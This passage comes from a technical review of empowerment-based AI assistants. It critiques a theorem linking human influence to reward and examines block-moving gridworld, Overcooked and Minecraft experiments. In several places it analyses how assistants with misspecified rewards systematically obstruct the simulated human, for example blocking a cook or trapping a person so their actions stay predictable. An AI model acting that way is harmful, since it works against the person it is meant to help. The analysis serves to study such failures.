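The assumption about goals is strong. Most arrangements of onions and plates in a kitchen are of no interest to anyone, but the theorem assumes they are no less likely to matter than a finished soup. Myers and colleagues say the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but would then need a correction term to favour the states people are more likely to want. Because $\mathcal{J}$ is an average over goals, even a correct theorem would guarantee nothing to an individual with a particular goal.

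### How the proof gets from influence to reward

The proof first combines the influence of individual actions into the information that a whole sequence of actions carries about one later state. This step uses a slightly different definition of effective empowerment, which treats all the human's past actions as known. The two definitions agree if the state includes this history.

Next, the proof lets $\gamma$ approach 1, which moves the later state further into the future. If every state stays reachable, a step to the left today has no effect on where the person will be in a million steps. But the step can still help predict where they will be, because it is evidence of what they want, which affects where they spend their time. All the information the action carries about the distant future therefore passes through the goal. Passing information through an intermediate variable cannot increase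 it (the data processing inequality), so the action carries at most as much information about the distant future as it does about the goal.

ESR is supposed to reward an assistant for increasing the person's influence over future states, but at long horizons only the information that the person's actions give about their goal remains in the proof. Such information does not generally imply success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that rewiring an interface can leave this information unchanged while the person achieves none of their goals. The theorem partly avoids this problem because it assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, who knows what each action does and would adjust to the new wiring.

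The last part of the proof connects goal information to reward. A human with a low $\beta$ acts almost at random whatever the goal is, so their actions reveal little about it. Lemma B.2 quantifies this randomness. For $k$ actions with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the human's choice is at least $\ln k - (\beta/e)^2$. According to Lemma B.3, the goal information is at most the square of $\beta/e$ times the average value of the human's actions. Replacing this average value with $\mathcal{J}$ gives the theorem.

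### A test with two rooms

We can test the theorem on a person who chooses at every step which of two rooms to be in next. The person always ends up in the room they chose, and the assistant does nothing. We divide one unit of reward at random between the rooms, scale it so that the person's lifetime reward is between 0 and 1, and set $\beta = 1$.

Because the person can switch rooms again at the next step, a single choice affects at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of their lifetime reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this fraction is so small that a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better room at most 52% of the time.

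Their influence is also small. The discounted future state is the next state only 10% of the time, and otherwise it depends mostly on later choices. Choosing the left room therefore raises the chance of finding the person there from about 50% to 55%, an influence of 0.005 nats. Summing over time multiplies this by ten, so effective empowerment is 0.05 nats.

| $\gamma$ | Effective empowerment | Reward the theorem requires | Actual average reward | Gain over random choices |
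|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 nats | 0.61 | 0.507 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 nats | 0.19 | 0.501 | 0.0008 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 nats | 0.06 | 0.500 | 0.00008 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value Myers and colleagues used to train their standard gridworld assistant, the theorem's inequality would require a reward of at least 0.61, but the person gets 0.507. This does not contradict the theorem, which only covers values of $\gamma$ close enough to 1. At 0.99 and 0.999 the inequality holds, but the reward it guarantees is less than the 0.5 the person would get by tossing a coin.

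A larger $\beta$ would make the person act on their preferences at these long horizons. But the difference between the two choices is at most about 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so $\beta$ would have to be in the hundreds for the person to choose reliably. The guaranteed reward is inversely proportional to $\beta$, so it would be very low.

### The reward assumption as printed

The example above puts rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but the paper's formula for the rewards does not. It says that

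$$\left(R + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\right)\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

is a random division of one unit among the states, where $R$ is the reward and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The average reward per step is then $-\gamma/|\mathcal{S}|$. With two rooms and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about −0.5 per step, or −50 over a lifetime. The theorem would then be false, because its left side cannot be negative.

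Myers and colleagues say the rewards have zero mean, so the formula is probably a misprint for $R/(1-\gamma) + 1/|\mathcal{S}|$. With this correction, a person who acts at random gets an average reward of zero, and $\mathcal{J}$ becomes the gain over random choices in the last column of the table. The theorem then fails in all three rows. It still fails as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the actual gain shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, faster than the required reward, which shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

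The proof does not account for this because it compares the two sides only in the limit. In the two rooms, both sides approach zero, so the inequality holds in the limit as $0 \le 0$. The proof's next step, that the inequality holds for any $\gamma$ close enough to 1, does not follow.

### A check on the lemma about goals

Lemma B.3 has a separate problem, even when the person makes only one choice. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and $\beta = 1$. The person picks the good action 73% of the time. Someone who sees the choice learns 0.111 nats about which action is good, but the lemma's upper bound on this information is $(0.731/e)^2$, which is 0.072 nats.

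The example refutes the argument for the lemma, because that argument does not depend on how the goals are distributed. It does not directly refute the theorem, whose goals, unlike the example's, divide the reward in every possible proportion.

Lemma B.2 holds here, since its limit of 0.135 nats is above 0.111. That limit depends on the largest gap between the values of two actions, which is 1 in the example. The proof of Lemma B.3 replaces this gap with the person's average gain over acting at random, 0.231, which makes the limit far too low (0.007 nats). The proof then drops the comparison with acting at random and uses the person's average value, 0.731, which raises the limit to 0.072 nats, still below 0.111.

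The lemma's bound also uses the wrong count for sequences of several actions. Ten choices between two options give 1,024 possible sequences, so their entropy can be as high as $\ln 1024$, or 6.9 nats. The printed bound is the logarithm of the product of the number of choices and the number of options, which here is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats.

A simpler inequality does hold for a single choice. The information that a Boltzmann-rational person's action gives about their goal is at most $\beta$ times their average gain over acting at random. In the example this limit is 0.231 nats, well above 0.111. The inequality holds because $\beta$ times the gain equals the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from the person's choice probabilities to random choice and one in the other direction. Neither can be negative, and the goal information is never more than the first divergence averaged over goals.

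With $\beta = 1$, 0.05 nats of goal information therefore guarantees a gain of at least 0.05 over random choice. This guarantee is much weaker than a reward of 0.61, and it concerns what an action reveals about the goal rather than how the action affects the world.

### Guarantees that hold under other assumptions

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a link between capacity and success for a fully rational person who makes one choice and might want any one of the possible outcomes. In its simplest form,

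$$\text{capacity} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{s} \max_a P(s \mid a)$$

where $\max_a P(s \mid a)$ is the person's best chance of bringing about outcome $s$. In the earlier two-action example, where left leads to A and right leads to B 90% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits. The inequality then guarantees an average success rate of at least 72% over the two goals. The true rate is 90%, and random choice would give 50%, so this guarantee is informative.

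Heitzig and Potham point out that the inequality stops holding as the person becomes less rational. If the person in the example is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, they succeed only 65% of the time, which is below the guaranteed 72%. The guarantee also uses capacity, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that increases effective empowerment by changing how varied the person's actions are.

Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee that does use realized information, but for an agent with a fixed set of skills. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The agent learns the reward function and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. On average, the reward from the best skill is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between the agent's skill and the later state. The guarantee doesn't require a long horizon or a value for $\beta$,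 but it assumes that the agent always finds the best skill.

Even with a minimum like this, more information can come with less reward. Ji and colleagues compare a state where two skills each lead reliably to their own outcome with one where three skills each reach their own outcome 77% of the time. The skills in the first state carry more information (1 bit, compared with 0.57 bits), but the average reward from the best skill is lower (0.80, compared with 0.95).

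This reversal depends on how the rewards are scaled. Ji and colleagues give rewards a larger variance when there are more outcomes, so that splitting one state into two does not change the results. If the variance were the same in both cases, the two reliable skills would do slightly better.

The guarantee also fails in continuous spaces. Suppose a person can set a dial to any of 1,000 positions within a millimetre. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the choice of position carries about 9 bits of information about the future, and it would carry more on a finer dial. But if the person's reward changes only gradually with position, all the settings are worth almost the same.

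Even with a finite number of states, the guarantee holds only if rewards vary independently everywhere. Ji and colleagues construct cases where the information is arbitrarily large but the rewards vary only in ways the skills cannot affect, so having a choice of skills gives no benefit.

The ESR paper, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, presents Theorem 3.1 as, to its authors' knowledge, the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, a later paper that shares three authors with it, cites it only as work on assistance and does not mention the theorem. The later paper calls the relation between empowerment and adapting to new tasks a longstanding open problem. The ESR paper's last listed revision is from January 2025, and the listing mentions no correction.

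Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, cite the theorem as the inspiration for using influence to measure what language-model agents can do. But they treat the link between influence and reward as a hypothesis and test it by comparing the two across agents and environments.

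## Case: moving blocks out of someone's way

No theorem guarantees that more influence brings more reward, so the evidence for ESR comes from experiments. The first used a small grid where heavy blocks get in the way of a simulated human walking towards a goal. Only the assistant can move the blocks, and it is not given the goal. Du and colleagues built this test for AvE, and Myers and colleagues later made it harder by adding blocks.

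### The original grid

In Du and colleagues' grid, the simulated human moves greedily toward the goal. The assistant sees the human and the blocks, and can push a block into any adjacent open square. A trial fails if the human has not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

Du and colleagues highlight two starting positions. In one, two blocks trap the human in a corner. In the other, the human is at the centre with a block on each side. They chose these extremes because empowerment is lowest in the corners of the grid and highest at the centre. Ji and colleagues also found that capacity peaks at the centre of an open grid. When they added walls, the gaps in the walls scored highly too, because an agent's choice of where to go next from a gap can greatly change how soon it reaches other squares.

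To score an arrangement of blocks, AvE samples 1,000 possible trajectories from it, counts the distinct states in which the human and the blocks end up, and takes the logarithm. It assumes that the human can step into any free adjacent square, but makes no assumption about which one they would choose. The score then enters the assistant's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

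Here $R_{\text{original}}$ covers anything the assistant should do regardless of the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the human's empowerment. The table gives the results of 100 trials with random goals.

| Assistant | Corner, two blocks | Centre, four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
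| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every possible square | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| AvE, counting end states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| AvE, variance of end states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Listing every square as a possible goal ensured that the right goal was on the list, but this did not fix goal inference. An assistant that was still unsure of the goal could push a block onto it, as could one that was mistaken about the goal.

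The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes methods that fail often look faster than they are. At the centre, the assistant that considered every square averaged 2.27 steps, the fewest of any assistant that didn't know the goal, but it succeeded only half the time. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, its average would be about 501. It is fairer to compare only the methods that always succeeded. Among those, AvE took 4.8 steps, nearly twice the 2.57 taken by inference from a correct list of two. An assistant that doesn't know the goal may clear the wrong side first.

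Du and colleagues did not include a baseline assistant that pushes blocks at random. With 1,000 steps available and goals only a few steps away, random pushing might also have freed the human quite often, so the 100% is hard to interpret.

### A cheaper score, and what it misses

The last row uses the spread of the end states, which also works in continuous spaces. Du and colleagues calculate this variance score as follows:

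1. Start a simulation at the present state.
2. Take $T$ random actions and record the final state.
3. Repeat this $N$ times.
4. Return the variance of the final states.

Variance measures how far apart the end states are, not how many there are. Suppose a person in a corridor can end up on any of five neighbouring squares. The count gives $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, and the variance is 2. If the person can reach only the two outermost squares, the count falls to 1 bit but the variance rises to 4. An assistant using the variance would prefer the second case.

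Neither score distinguishes control from chance. On the slick ice described earlier, a person moving at random can end up on the same four squares as on dry ground, so the count and the variance are the same in both places, even though the person on ice has no influence over where they end up. ESR would distinguish the two cases if its networks were accurate.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues illustrated this problem with a wheelchair. The reviewer asked what it would do if its reward were the variance, since using a pedestrian crossing almost always gets the occupant to the other side, while jaywalking has many possible outcomes. Other reviewers complained that the paper never characterized the variance score rigorously, and that it drew conclusions about empowerment from experiments that used the score as a substitute. Du and colleagues responded by testing the variance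 score in the grid. This satisfied the first reviewer, but another lowered their rating slightly because the analysis still lacked rigour. The meta-review recommended acceptance but listed the simple environments and the assumptions about noise as clear limitations. The variance score needs noise that is about equal in every state and small compared with the effects of actions.

The variance score takes less computation, which let Du and colleagues test AvE with people. They had 20 participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A software copilot could override the player when it estimated that another action would do better by a set margin. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one whose reward included the variance score. They also reported more control with the second copilot, 4.7 against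 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The result is good evidence that the score can help people steer something unstable. It is weaker evidence that a copilot can help without inferring the player's goal, because both copilots also earned reward for landing at the right site. They couldn't see the site, but they could see the player's last 20 actions and might have inferred the site from those. The weight on the variance score was only 0.001. When Du and colleagues raised the weight too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

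### Up to ten blocks

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues ran the block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, and trained each assistant from 20 random starting points. Their illustrated training example uses a five-by-five grid, where ten blocks fill 40% of the squares. They say the original test had two blocks, though Du and colleagues' centre case had four.

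They compared ESR with four alternatives:

- AvE.
- Du and colleagues' goal inference, which also has a world model, meaning that it can predict what each move will do. ESR has no such model.
- Reward inference with IQ-Learn, a method that learns Q-values from behaviour and works backwards to the rewards. If an action has a Q-value of 10 and the discounted value of the next state is 9, the action itself must have earned 1. Errors in the learned Q-values therefore become errors in what the assistant tries to achieve.
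- An assistant that acts at random.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, but ESR took longer. This is expected, because AvE can score an arrangement from the start by simulating it, while ESR's networks begin with random weights and have to learn to estimate influence. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more reward than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on every version except the easiest.

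Myers and colleagues published these results only as learning curves. The values below are approximate and come from the scales of the plots, so the rewards show only roughly how high the best curves reach.

| Blocks | Highest rewards, approximately | Training steps shown, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 400,000 |
| 7 | 20 | 600,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 million |

The description of the experiment omits how the reward is calculated, so readers can use these numbers to compare methods but can't convert them to a success rate.

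### Why AvE might do worse than chance

An assistant with a useless reward should do about as well as one that acts at random. To do worse, it has to get in the way systematically. Myers and colleagues attribute AvE's failure to the size of the problem, because a fixed number of simulations covers a smaller share of the possible futures as blocks are added. That would make the score noisy, but noise alone would only push the assistant towards random behaviour.

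Another possible cause is that AvE values every reachable square equally. This matters little in a nearly empty grid, where the assistant can leave a block almost anywhere without getting in the human's way. A crowded grid has few such places, and AvE gives no extra weight to keeping the goal or the route to it clear. Du and colleagues found that an assistant using the variance score occasionally blocked the goal even in their easier grid. ESR learns from where the human goes, so it gives more weight to squares the human tends to visit.

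The experiment cannot separate these explanations because ESR differs from AvE in two ways. It estimates influence with contrastive networks instead of simulations, and it targets the influence the human actually exerts (effective empowerment) instead of the influence they could have (capacity). Testing an exact calculation of effective empowerment, or a contrastive estimate of capacity, would have shown which change mattered.

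It is also unclear which version of AvE Myers and colleagues tested. They describe it as the variance of the final states, which was the slower version in Du and colleagues' grid. If they used that version, part of ESR's advantage may come from comparing it with the weaker of the two scores. AvE's drop from 100% success with four blocks to worse than random in the harder grids is abrupt enough that implementation details could matter.

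### Taking out the assistant's action

ESR learned less well when Myers and colleagues removed the assistant's current action from both networks, especially with many blocks.

The more blocks there are, the more information the missing input would have given the networks. If each block can move in four directions, the assistant has up to 8 possible pushes with two blocks and up to 40 with ten. A network that receives the current push as input can rule out most of the candidate futures in the batch. Without that input, it has to learn how the human's step affects the future while allowing for dozens of pushes that the human had nothing to do with. In principle, the effect of the push cancels when ESR subtracts one score from the other, but both scores contain errors that may not cancel.

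Timing may also contribute. If the networks receive the assistant's push as input, the reward can immediately reflect that the push has given the human's current step more influence over future states. Otherwise, the change shows up clearly only one step later, when the state includes the block's new position. The assistant can still learn which push was responsible, but less directly.

### An assistant that takes the best reward now

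In the other ablation, Myers and colleagues set the discount factor in the assistant's Q-learning to zero. This greedy assistant chose whichever action was expected to give the human the most influence at that step, and did far worse than the standard one with $\gamma = 0.9$.

It still counted the later effects of the human's present action, which are part of ESR's reward. But it left out the influence of the human's later actions, which accounts for most of the benefit of moving a block.

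Suppose one push leaves the human with 0.5 bits of influence at every step. Another push blocks the human for one step, but gives them 2 bits at every step after that. The greedy assistant picks the first, because it compares 0.5 with 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is $0.5/(1-0.9)$, or 5 bits, for the first push and $0.9 \times 2/(1-0.9)$, or 18 bits, for the second. Choices like this should be common in a crowded grid, where the assistant often has to move one block to make room for another.

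### What a small grid can and cannot show

Myers and colleagues present the grid as a test of whether contrastive representations estimate empowerment effectively, but they compare reward. They could have tested the estimates directly, because the five-by-five grid with two blocks is small enough to calculate the human's influence exactly and compare it with the networks' output.

They plot the estimated mutual information during training. It soon becomes positive and stays positive, which they take as a sign that ESR can reward helpful actions. However, the estimate includes an unknown constant, so its sign is not very informative. Even a correct positive value would give the assistant no guidance if it were the same in every state. The assistant needs the estimate to be higher when the human is free than when trapped, and the rise in reward is better evidence of that than the estimate's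 sign.

The grid also favours the idea behind both methods because, as one of AvE's reviewers pointed out, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. It has no hazards that a person would rather have closed off. It also involves no long-term plans, since opposite corners of a five-by-five grid are eight steps apart and $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the assistant a horizon of about ten. With only one human present, the experiment can't test whether help for one person comes at another's expense, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested by adding a bystander.

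A real person would not have the patience to train the assistant for as long as the simulated human does. At one step per second, the 1.5 million steps plotted for ten blocks would take more than 17 days without a break, with an assistant that starts out pushing blocks at random. In Du and colleagues' study, participants played 50 games with each copilot, after 500 games of pretraining with a simulated player. ESR would probably need similar pretraining before it could be trained with a real person.

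## Case: cooking together in Overcooked

Myers and colleagues' second experiment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and earn points by serving food. The assistant can also do part of the work in this setting, whereas in the block-moving grid it could help only by clearing a path.

### The game and the kitchens

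*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version to study how well AI agents cooperate with people. Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. At every step, each cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, such as a pot or a pile of onions.

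Myers and colleagues report scores for three of the five standard kitchens:

- Cramped Room has one pot and so little floor space that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area. One is closer to the onions and the other is closer to the serving counter.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop with two pots. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that efficient play there usually requires both pots, and cooks who move in compatible directions.

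The three kitchens that Myers and colleagues used are probably the easier ones. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) compares a varied group of simulated partners in all five kitchens. The partners behaved more alike in these three than in the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where they had distinct playing styles. Forced Coordination would have been a good test for ESR, because neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. What the human can achieve there depends almost entirely on what the assistant passes across the counter.

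### The simulated cook

The human in this experiment is a neural network from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. They used behaviour cloning, training it to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. The recordings came from Carroll and colleagues, who had about 16 pairs of online workers play each kitchen for around three minutes. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its input is a hand-designed list of features, such as the distance to the nearest onion and whether the cook is next to an empty counter.

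The clone has no goal of its own. It picks one of six actions at random, with probabilities that depend on what the recorded players did, so its choice between two pots is also random. Effective empowerment counts the effects of that random choice as the human's influence. The recorded players also all had the same aim, to serve soup. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can help without being told the goal, but not whether it can help people who want different things.

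Carroll and colleagues found that their clones also sometimes got stuck repeating an action forever, such as walking into each other. They added a rule that makes a clone act randomly after three steps in the same position. Laidlaw and Dragan left this rule out. Their paper also doesn't cover Asymmetric Advantages, so it is unclear where the human in that kitchen came from.

Myers and colleagues describe only one human policy, so they may have tested ESR's assistant with the same policy it trained with. Carroll and colleagues trained their assistant with one clone and tested it with another, built from different recordings. An assistant trained with the test clone itself scored higher, partly because it could adapt to that clone's habits. If ESR's assistant had the same advantage, its scores may overstate how well it would work with someone new.

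Some evidence suggests that training with a clone can carry over to people. In a study with 60 participants, Carroll and colleagues found that an assistant trained with a clone worked better with real players than assistants trained only with other AI agents, though the advantage was smaller than in simulation. But that assistant's reward came from delivering soups, not from the human's influence.

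*OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game does not adequately test cooperation with unfamiliar partners, because an agent that has seen enough different situations in training can often succeed even if it has not learned to coordinate with strangers.

### What "image-based" means here

Myers and colleagues' assistant receives a grid of simple features rather than pictures, although they call Overcooked an image-based environment. They used *JaxMARL* (2023), a package of multi-agent environments that run quickly on graphics processors. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that each agent in JaxMARL's version of Overcooked receives a grid with 26 layers. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark that uses the same format, lists what the layers encode: the positions of walls, cooks, onions, plates, pots and serving counters, as well as cooking progress and what each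 cook is holding.

For a kitchen five squares wide and four high, this comes to 520 numbers, while a small colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has more than 21,000. The layers also remove most of the need for visual recognition. Pots have their own layer, for example, so the networks don't have to learn what a pot looks like. The experiment shows that ESR can handle a richer state than a grid of blocks, but leaves open whether it can learn from camera images.

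### The scores

| Assistant | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |
| Random | 69.26 | 59.36 | 6.02 |
| Reward inference | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 5.96 ± 0.20 |
| AvE | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 5.69 ± 0.93 |

The numbers after ± appear to be standard errors, as in the gridworld plots. Myers and colleagues averaged over 5 training runs in Coordination Ring and 15 in Cramped Room. They don't give the number of runs for Asymmetric Advantages, which appears in their table but not in their description of the experiment. They also give no ± values for the random assistant.

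ESR has the highest score in every kitchen. How large its advantage looks depends on the comparison:

| Kitchen | ESR compared with reward inference | ESR compared with random | Reward inference compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | +19% | +21% | +2% |
| Coordination Ring | +41% | +40% | −1% |
| Cramped Room | +133% | +32% | −43% |

The 133% figure is mostly due to a weak baseline. ESR beats reward inference by 52 points in Cramped Room, but even a random assistant beats it by 30. The gains over random, between 21% and 40%, are a better measure of how much ESR helps.

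The evidence is strongest in Cramped Room, where ESR's lead over the random assistant is more than five times its standard error. In Asymmetric Advantages, the lead is only about 2.4 times as large as the standard error, without accounting for any error in the random assistant's score.

The 40% gain in Coordination Ring is small in absolute terms. If all the points come from served soups, a score of 8.40 means 0.42 soups per episode, compared with 0.30 for the random assistant, or about one extra soup every eight episodes. In Cramped Room, the same calculation gives 4.6 soups per episode instead of 3.5.

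Carroll and colleagues provide a rough baseline for these scores. They discarded recordings in which two people scored less than one person could have scored alone, which they put at about 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages and 150 in Coordination Ring. Their recordings lasted about 1,200 steps, so over the 400 steps they used for testing, the equivalent scores are about 73, 93 and 50 points. Myers and colleagues do not state their episode length. If it was also 400 steps, the clone and ESR's assistant together outscored one person working alone only in Cramped Room. In Coordination Ring, they scored about a sixth of what one person could have scored alone.

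### Why a random assistant is hard to beat

AvE scored 93% less than the random assistant in Cramped Room and 38% less in Asymmetric Advantages. As in the gridworld, an assistant must systematically get in the way to score this far below a random one.

The clone's tendency to get stuck may be part of the reason. Suppose the clone walks into the assistant and keeps trying to walk forward. A random assistant soon moves away, and the clone continues. An assistant whose reward favours staying in one place could block the clone for the rest of the episode. ESR gives its assistant a reason to move, because a blocked cook has almost no influence on what happens next.

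Myers and colleagues don't report a score for an assistant that always stands still, which would have been a useful comparison. If blocking is the main problem, that assistant should score below the random one. They also don't report an assistant that earns its reward directly from soups, although Carroll and colleagues had trained one this way with cloned humans, as had Laidlaw and Dragan. Its score would have shown how much help is possible in each kitchen and how much of that help ESR provides.

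### Following the human to a pot

Myers and colleagues illustrate what ESR learned with a moment from Coordination Ring. One pot is nearly full of onions and the other is empty. The assistant waits until the human puts an onion in the empty pot, then adds another to the same pot. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant follows the human's lead because it is maximizing the impact of the human's action.

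This explanation is plausible, but following the human may not increase their influence. Suppose the human is equally likely to choose either pot. Their onion stays in the pot whether or not the assistant adds another, so the next state reveals the choice in both cases, and the influence one step ahead is 1 bit. If the assistant follows, the choice can also affect where the next soup cooks and where both cooks go next. But a pot that fills sooner also empties sooner, which removes the evidence of the choice, so following could raise or lower the influence over longer horizons. Comparing ESR's estimates for following the human and for filling the other pot could settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

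Following may not be the best way to make soup, either. Cooking starts only when a pot has three onions. If the fuller pot needs just one more, putting the assistant's onion there is usually the faster way to make soup.

An assistant can also learn to follow without any reward for influence. Carroll and colleagues trained one in the same kitchen, rewarding it for soups and pairing it with a model that imitated human play. When it carried onions, it tended to adapt to the human's choice of route. When it was taking a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if the human was in the way. Adapting helped it avoid collisions, while agents trained only with copies of themselves kept walking into people. ESR's assistant might also have learned to follow because doing so avoids collisions, which reduce the human's influence. We can't tell from a single illustrated moment which explanation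 is right, or how often the assistant behaves this way.

### How the baseline infers a reward

Many methods for inferring rewards alternate between two tasks. They guess a reward, train an agent to maximize it, compare the agent's behaviour with the person's, and revise the guess. *IQ-Learn* (2021), the baseline in both of ESR's experiments, avoids this loop by learning only Q-values. It assumes that the person chooses actions with probability

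$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. If a cook in some state interacts with the pot 80% of the time and stands still 20% of the time, then interacting must have a Q-value that is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, higher. As in the gridworld, the inferred reward for a step is then $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state.

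The formula for $\pi$ describes a Boltzmann-rational person, and Laidlaw and Dragan found that this is a poor model of Overcooked players. Even when they gave a Boltzmann-rational model the true reward, it predicted real players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens they tested. The model assumes that mistakes are independent, but people made the same ones repeatedly. In addition, most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, and leaving these out improved the model's predictions.

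They conclude that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour. IQ-Learn can still find a reward that fits, because it can reward the player for anything, including standing still. An assistant that maximizes this reward may help the player stand still.

There may be a more basic problem with using IQ-Learn to train an assistant. Suppose the assistant receives the inferred reward for each of the human's actions, calculated from the state that actually comes next. Each step subtracts the value of the next state, and these values combine with the Q-values of the following steps. Over a long episode, the discounted total is

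$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t,a^H_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ln \pi(a^H_t \mid s_t)$$

The assistant cannot change the starting state, so it can increase this total only by making the human's actions more predictable to the model. If the model is accurate, the assistant receives −0.69 per step on average when the human chooses evenly between two actions, and −0.06 when the human takes the same action 99% of the time. It therefore receives more reward for trapping the human in a corner where they always stand still than for giving them a real choice between two pots. ESR's reward tends to have the opposite effect, because a predictable human can have little measured influence.

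This problem does not affect IQ-Learn's original use, imitating a demonstrator, because a single agent that copies someone needs only the Q-values. It also may not have affected the Overcooked results, because Myers and colleagues say only that they recovered the reward from a learned Q-value. If they subtracted the average value of the next state in past data, instead of the value of the actual next state, the assistant would also have earned reward for reaching better states than usual. But a preference for predictable humans would help explain why reward inference did so much worse than chance in Cramped Room.

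The experiment therefore shows that ESR outperformed one reward-inference method, which did at best 2% better than acting randomly. It is weak evidence about reward inference in general. Overcooked has a simple goal that never changes, so an assistant that inferred the goal from a short list would only need the list to include "serve soup". It would still have to learn to work with the clone, but Carroll and colleagues had already shown that an assistant with the right reward can do that.

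### A stronger way to infer goals

AssistanceZero, the house-building Minecraft assistant described at the start, is a much stronger example of goal inference. Laidlaw and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block, counting air. The human and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each block they correctly place or remove, and −1 for each mistake. Only the human can see the design of the house.

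AssistanceZero's network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a prediction of the type of block the design has at each position;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The assistant uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions, then chooses its next action based on the results. It can start helping without first settling on one design.

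Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has to learn both what the human wants and how to help from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks PPO placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra tuning, its assistant built about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero did just as well when they switched off its simulations after training, so its advantage came from using simulations during training rather than from extra computation while helping.

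Laidlaw and colleagues also put more effort into their simulated human than went into the one in the Overcooked experiment. They compared eight models, some of which learned from 18 recorded episodes with five people. Models that only maximized reward predicted people's actions badly, as in Overcooked, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. They chose a model that combined imitation with planning. It needed 245 place and break actions to build alone, and 179 with AssistanceZero's help. Two assistants based on imitation, one of which worked like code autocomplete, saved it only four or five actions.

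Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and 4.0 to the human expert. Players particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed other incorrect blocks itself.

These results show that reward inference can work in a task far more complex than Overcooked, but they don't show that it works better than ESR. Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO and imitation, not with ESR, and the two methods' published scores come from different games. AssistanceZero also had information that ESR doesn't use, including a collection of houses to learn from and, during training, the simulated human's goal.

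The choice of game would affect a direct comparison between ESR and AssistanceZero. In the building game, an assistant helps largely by doing the human's work for them. A correctly placed block does not necessarily give the human more influence over anything, so ESR's assistant might have little reason to place it. In Overcooked, the goal is always the same, so AssistanceZero would have no goal to infer. A fair comparison would need people with varied goals and a task where an assistant can help both by doing some of the work and by removing obstacles.

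## What makes training stable or unstable

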